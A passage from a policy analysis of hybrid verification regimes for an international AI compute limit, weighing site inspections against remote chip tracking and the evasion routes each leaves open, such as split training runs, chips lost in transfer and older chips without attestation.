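These numbers are based on the assumption that visiting a holding that breaks the rules always exposes the violation. A visit should expose an owner who has moved the chips elsewhere and faked their location, since the inspector will find an empty rack. But if the chips are still there and are taking part in a forbidden run over the internet, the inspector will see an ordinary server doing ordinary-looking work. To catch this, inspectors need the right to check what the server is running, or at least how much data it exchanges and with whom. Random selection from the register will also miss any holding that was never registered.

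The visits also have to be independent of the tracking. A government that helps its universities fake their chips' locations can also warn them about visits by its own inspectors, so foreign inspectors would have to draw the sample and arrive at short notice. The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, which one country can request when it suspects another of a violation, but the United States and China could apparently each veto an inspection of its own territory. A fixed annual quota of random visits that needs no further approval would avoid these vetoes.

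Human sources can overlap with both inspections and chip tracking. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to build one, so the government would have to hire one of them, and its staff might talk. Similarly, somebody who secretly collects chips from many small owners gives each owner something to report. A government that controls all the holdings itself runs less of this risk.

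### When one compromise defeats every chip

Remote tracking looks very strong if each chip is a separate chance to catch the violator. Suppose that diverting a chip carries only a 1 percent chance of detection. If a violator diverts 1,000 chips and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one gives the operation away is

1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.99996

But chips of the same model share their design, their firmware and often their flaws, so someone who learns how to extract the secret key from one may be able to extract it from all of them. This is a common-mode failure, in which a single fault defeats many safeguards at once. For a violator with such a method, compromising the thousandth chip is no riskier than compromising the first, and tracking no longer provides any guarantee.

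The table compares independent failures with a case in which the violator has a 60 percent chance of possessing a method that defeats every chip. The 60 percent figure is again only an illustration.

| Chips diverted | Chance of detection if failures are independent | Chance with a possible common-mode failure |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 28% | 11% |
| 100 | 63% | 25% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 40% |

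If a common-mode failure is possible, the chance of detection never rises above 40 percent, however many chips the violator diverts. This is one way to arrive at the 0.40 in the earlier model. The table also shows a weakness in an agreement with MIRI's limit, because a violator who needs only two holdings of 16 chips has a good chance of escaping detection even if the failures are independent.

The record that Baker and colleagues collect suggests a serious risk that someone will find a method that defeats every chip. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel reports that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's features for protecting confidential computing and secure startup. The iPhone's startup protection has improved, and publicly known methods for breaking it now work only on phones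 that have missed several years of updates. But Apple controls both the design and the updates, whereas a verifier may have to rely on chips that a rival country designed.

If a chip security feature is broken, a hybrid regime has an advantage over one that tracks every chip and inspects none. The large sites still have their inspectors, cameras and seals, and the authorities have far fewer chips to replace or collect. Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws but usually not hardware flaws. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At that price, replacing 100,000 dispersed chips would cost $3 billion, while replacing a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would cost $1.5 trillion.

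At large sites, inspectors can make sure that chips stay switched off after a failed check. Nobody can confirm this remotely for thousands of small holdings, especially when a chip is compromised. An agreement could therefore reserve space at declared sites for dispersed chips that fail a check. Running 100,000 H100-equivalents there would take about 100 megawatts, but storing them switched off would take almost no power.

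A register of chips can fail all at once, as the chips themselves can. If tracking and random visits both rely on one register, an official who deletes 1,000 entries hides those chips from both. The regime could guard against this by keeping copies of it in several countries and comparing them with the manufacturers' own production records.

A failure among the dispersed chips may also damage the rest of the regime. Barnett points out that governments may lose confidence in verification merely because they believe subversion is likely, and may refuse to take part. If China discovered that American universities had been faking their chips' locations, it might well stop trusting American declarations about large data centres too, even if inspectors there had found nothing wrong.

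### Chips that move across the line

A hybrid applies different rules to inspected clusters and tracked chips, which creates an exploitable boundary that a single set of rules would not have. Chips will cross this boundary legally all the time, such as when a data centre sells old servers to a university, or a start-up outgrows its machine room and moves into a declared site.

When a declared site sells a chip, the chip moves from inspection to tracking. If inspectors cross it off their list when it leaves and the tracking authority adds it only when it arrives, no one is responsible for it in transit. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s replaces a fifth of them every year and sells the old ones to small owners. If 1 percent of those disappear on the way, whoever takes them gains 200 chips a year, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two months at the speed assumed in the MIRI draft.

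The MIRI draft would require advance notice and approval for transfers. A hybrid would also need a rule keeping the old custodian responsible until the new one has confirmed the serial number and completed a first remote check. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent for monitoring exits. It let inspectors watch the gates of certain factories around the clock and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A server fits in a van, and Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do, so gate checks would have to include opening boxes and reading serial numbers.

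The strength of the combination also depends on which way chips move. Barnett thinks that the wide spread of AI hardware may be effectively irreversible. Every chip sold out of a declared site adds to the group under weaker checks, and recovering it means finding the new owner, who may not want to give it up. An agreement could let chips move freely into declared sites but require a permit for each one that leaves, with a cap on the total.

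### Small holdings that join together

Location checks would not reveal that 25 small owners in one city had moved their chips into a single warehouse. The owners might even return the chips to their registered addresses whenever an inspector announces a visit. The MIRI draft bans such rotation, but inspectors would still need a way to detect it.

Combining the two methods helps detect chips that have been moved from their registered locations. Inspectors could visit several registered holdings in a city unannounced on the same morning, which would leave no time to bring all the chips back. Electricity meters offer another check. Forty H100s draw around 65 kilowatts with cooling, so if a university's chips are supposedly busy on the premises but its load has dropped by that amount, the discrepancy should be investigated. The owner could say that the chips are idle, which will sometimes be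 true, but it would be more suspicious if twenty-five owners in one city gave the same explanation.

Holdings that join over the internet are harder to find because every chip is still at its registered location. Scher and Thiergart favour concentrating on tracking chips instead of searching for secret sites, partly because many data centres can act as one. This favours the register in a hybrid regime, but a register of locations does not show which holdings are working together.

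### Large jobs split to stay below the line

AI developers could avoid a reporting rule by splitting a large training run into smaller ones, much as bank customers sometimes split a large deposit, which regulators call structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, examines how cloud providers could catch developers who do this. It is the most detailed argument that splitting is detectable, but the analysis is theoretical and has not been tested with real customers.

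A developer could train a model in parts, one after another, passing the partly trained model from one account to the next. It could also run the parts at the same time on several accounts that exchange updates. Or it could disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers know who their customers are, and that they share reports about large jobs with each other or a regulator. The providers record each job's hardware, running time and network traffic, but not its code or data. They then apply a procedure with two stages:

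1. They compare each job with three thresholds, for total operations, speed, and bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two as possible training, and a job below all three as something else.
2. For each customer, they add up the training and possible training jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined operations or speed are too high, they flag the customer for inspection.

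Splitting a training run over time is unlikely to help a developer evade verification, because dividing it into ten parts changes neither the total number of operations nor the speed needed to finish by a certain date. Disguising the run also has limited value, since adding fake activity doesn't reduce the computing that the training needs.

The speed threshold causes trouble when the limit on training is low. Seferis and Fist want the threshold low enough that a forbidden run kept below it would take at least three years. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 1,070 H100s at full rated speed. Few customers rent that many, so investigating them all is practical. For MIRI's limit, the threshold is about 11 H100s, so a provider would have to investigate anyone who rented two standard servers.

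A customer could also escape detection by splitting training into many very small jobs. Seferis and Fist suggest screening individual jobs at 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26. A job on one server with eight H100s would stay below 10^24 for four years. It would also be far below the speed threshold, and a single server has no fast links to other servers. The procedure would therefore not classify the job as training or add it to the customer's total, even if the customer ran hundreds like it. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that training split into many small, nearly independent parts would be especially hard to detect, and say that detecting it may require attestation by the hardware.

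They doubt that this will work for frontier models. The low-communication experiments they knew of at the time used four groups of eight chips and models with at most about a billion weights. They argue that a 500-fold reduction in traffic would still leave plenty of traffic to notice, and that the exchanges would come at regular intervals.

This margin can disappear quickly, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so sending that much for each of 100,000 updates would come to 20,000 terabytes. Suppose the provider flags any customer who sends more than a thousandth of that, or 20 terabytes. A developer who exchanges updates only once every 500 steps would still send 40 terabytes and be flagged. But with settings from Rahman's model, which exchanges updates every 19 steps and compresses each about 150-fold, the total falls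 to 7 terabytes. The provider could lower the threshold further, but it might then flag a customer who moves the same amount of data for an innocent reason, such as downloading a model of that size 35 times.

The regular intervals may not last either. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that volunteers on several continents trained over the internet. Its groups exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and the operators could have delayed each exchange by several steps to hide the pattern. Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect parallel splitting from the amount of data and the addresses it goes to, but this will be difficult unless the providers share information. They also think current work on customer checks and monitoring is too slow to deal with the problem.

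The AAAI study makes a good case that large cloud companies could catch a customer who splits a frontier-sized run into a few big pieces. This strengthens the inspected side of a hybrid regime, because those companies' data centres would be declared sites. It helps much less with dispersed chips. A university that owns its servers has no cloud provider to record its jobs, and thousands of small owners cannot share reports as easily as ten companies can. Adding up jobs by customer would also miss a violator who registers chips under different names.

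The authorities could borrow the basic idea for the register, however. They could record who ultimately controls each holding, add up all the chips under common control, and require an inspection when the total passes the dividing line, even if the chips are in different cities. That would stop a company from avoiding inspection by splitting its chips among subsidiaries. The authorities would still need visits, traffic records or an informant to detect a government directing supposedly independent owners.

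Splitting also makes a violation harder to stop. If inspectors find one holding and switch it off, the others can continue. Kryś and colleagues describe networks with no central computer that reorganise themselves when machines are lost and accept replacements. Finding one holding proves the violation, but ending it requires finding most of the others, so inspectors may do better to record what the first holding communicates with before disconnecting it.

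### Older chips that cannot attest

The model gives all dispersed chips the same 0.40 chance of detection, but an average can include chips with a much lower chance. Suppose half of the chips are new and support remote checks that catch 80 percent of violations, while the other half are old and don't support remote checks. The average is still 0.40, but a violator who uses only old chips has zero chance of being detected.

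Old chips are also well suited to a hidden run. Rahman finds that the A100, the H100's predecessor, is often the best choice because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. The memory limit in the revised MIRI draft removes part of this advantage only for owners who obey it.

Engineers could add a secure processor to an old chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and would fit existing chips. But an owner who plans to cheat will not volunteer to install the device. Declared sites need it least, but it would be easiest to install there because inspectors can watch.

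A hybrid regime can deal with this by sorting chips by their security features as well as by how many an owner has. New chips with working security features could stay in small holdings. Owners of old chips would have to move them to a declared site, have them retrofitted under supervision, or sell them to a government buyer. This rule would cost small owners more, but without it the chips with the weakest security features would accumulate in small holdings, where verification depends on those features.

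### Which weaknesses remain

The table compares a hybrid regime with inspection or tracking used alone. "Created" means the weakness arises because the rules change at the dividing line.

| Weakness | Effect of combining the methods | Design choice that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote checks do not show what a chip computes | Inherited from tracking | Whether inspectors make random visits to small holdings and can examine their work and traffic |
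| Some chips were never registered | Inherited from both methods | How thoroughly the authorities compare the register with factory and sales records |
| Military sites restrict access | Inherited from inspection | Whether these sites must accept strong automated checks or switch their chips off |
| Inspectors have too many sites to visit | Reduced | How low the line is, and whether the inspectors saved at large sites visit small holdings |
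| One security flaw exposes every tracked chip | Reduced, because fewer chips depend on remote checks | Whether there is a cap on dispersed chips and space to take them in after a failure |
| Chips disappear on the way out of a declared site | Created | Whether the old custodian stays responsible until the new one has checked the chip |
| Small holdings secretly combine | Created | Whether visits are unannounced and simultaneous, and whether traffic between holdings is limited |
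| Owners split chips or jobs to stay below the line | Created | Whether the authorities add up everything under common control |
| A violator cheats a little on both sides | Created | Whether each side looks for violations well below the limit, and one body adds up the results |
| Old chips without security features collect in small holdings | Inherited from tracking, and worse if the rules look only at size | Whether chips that cannot attest must go to declared sites |
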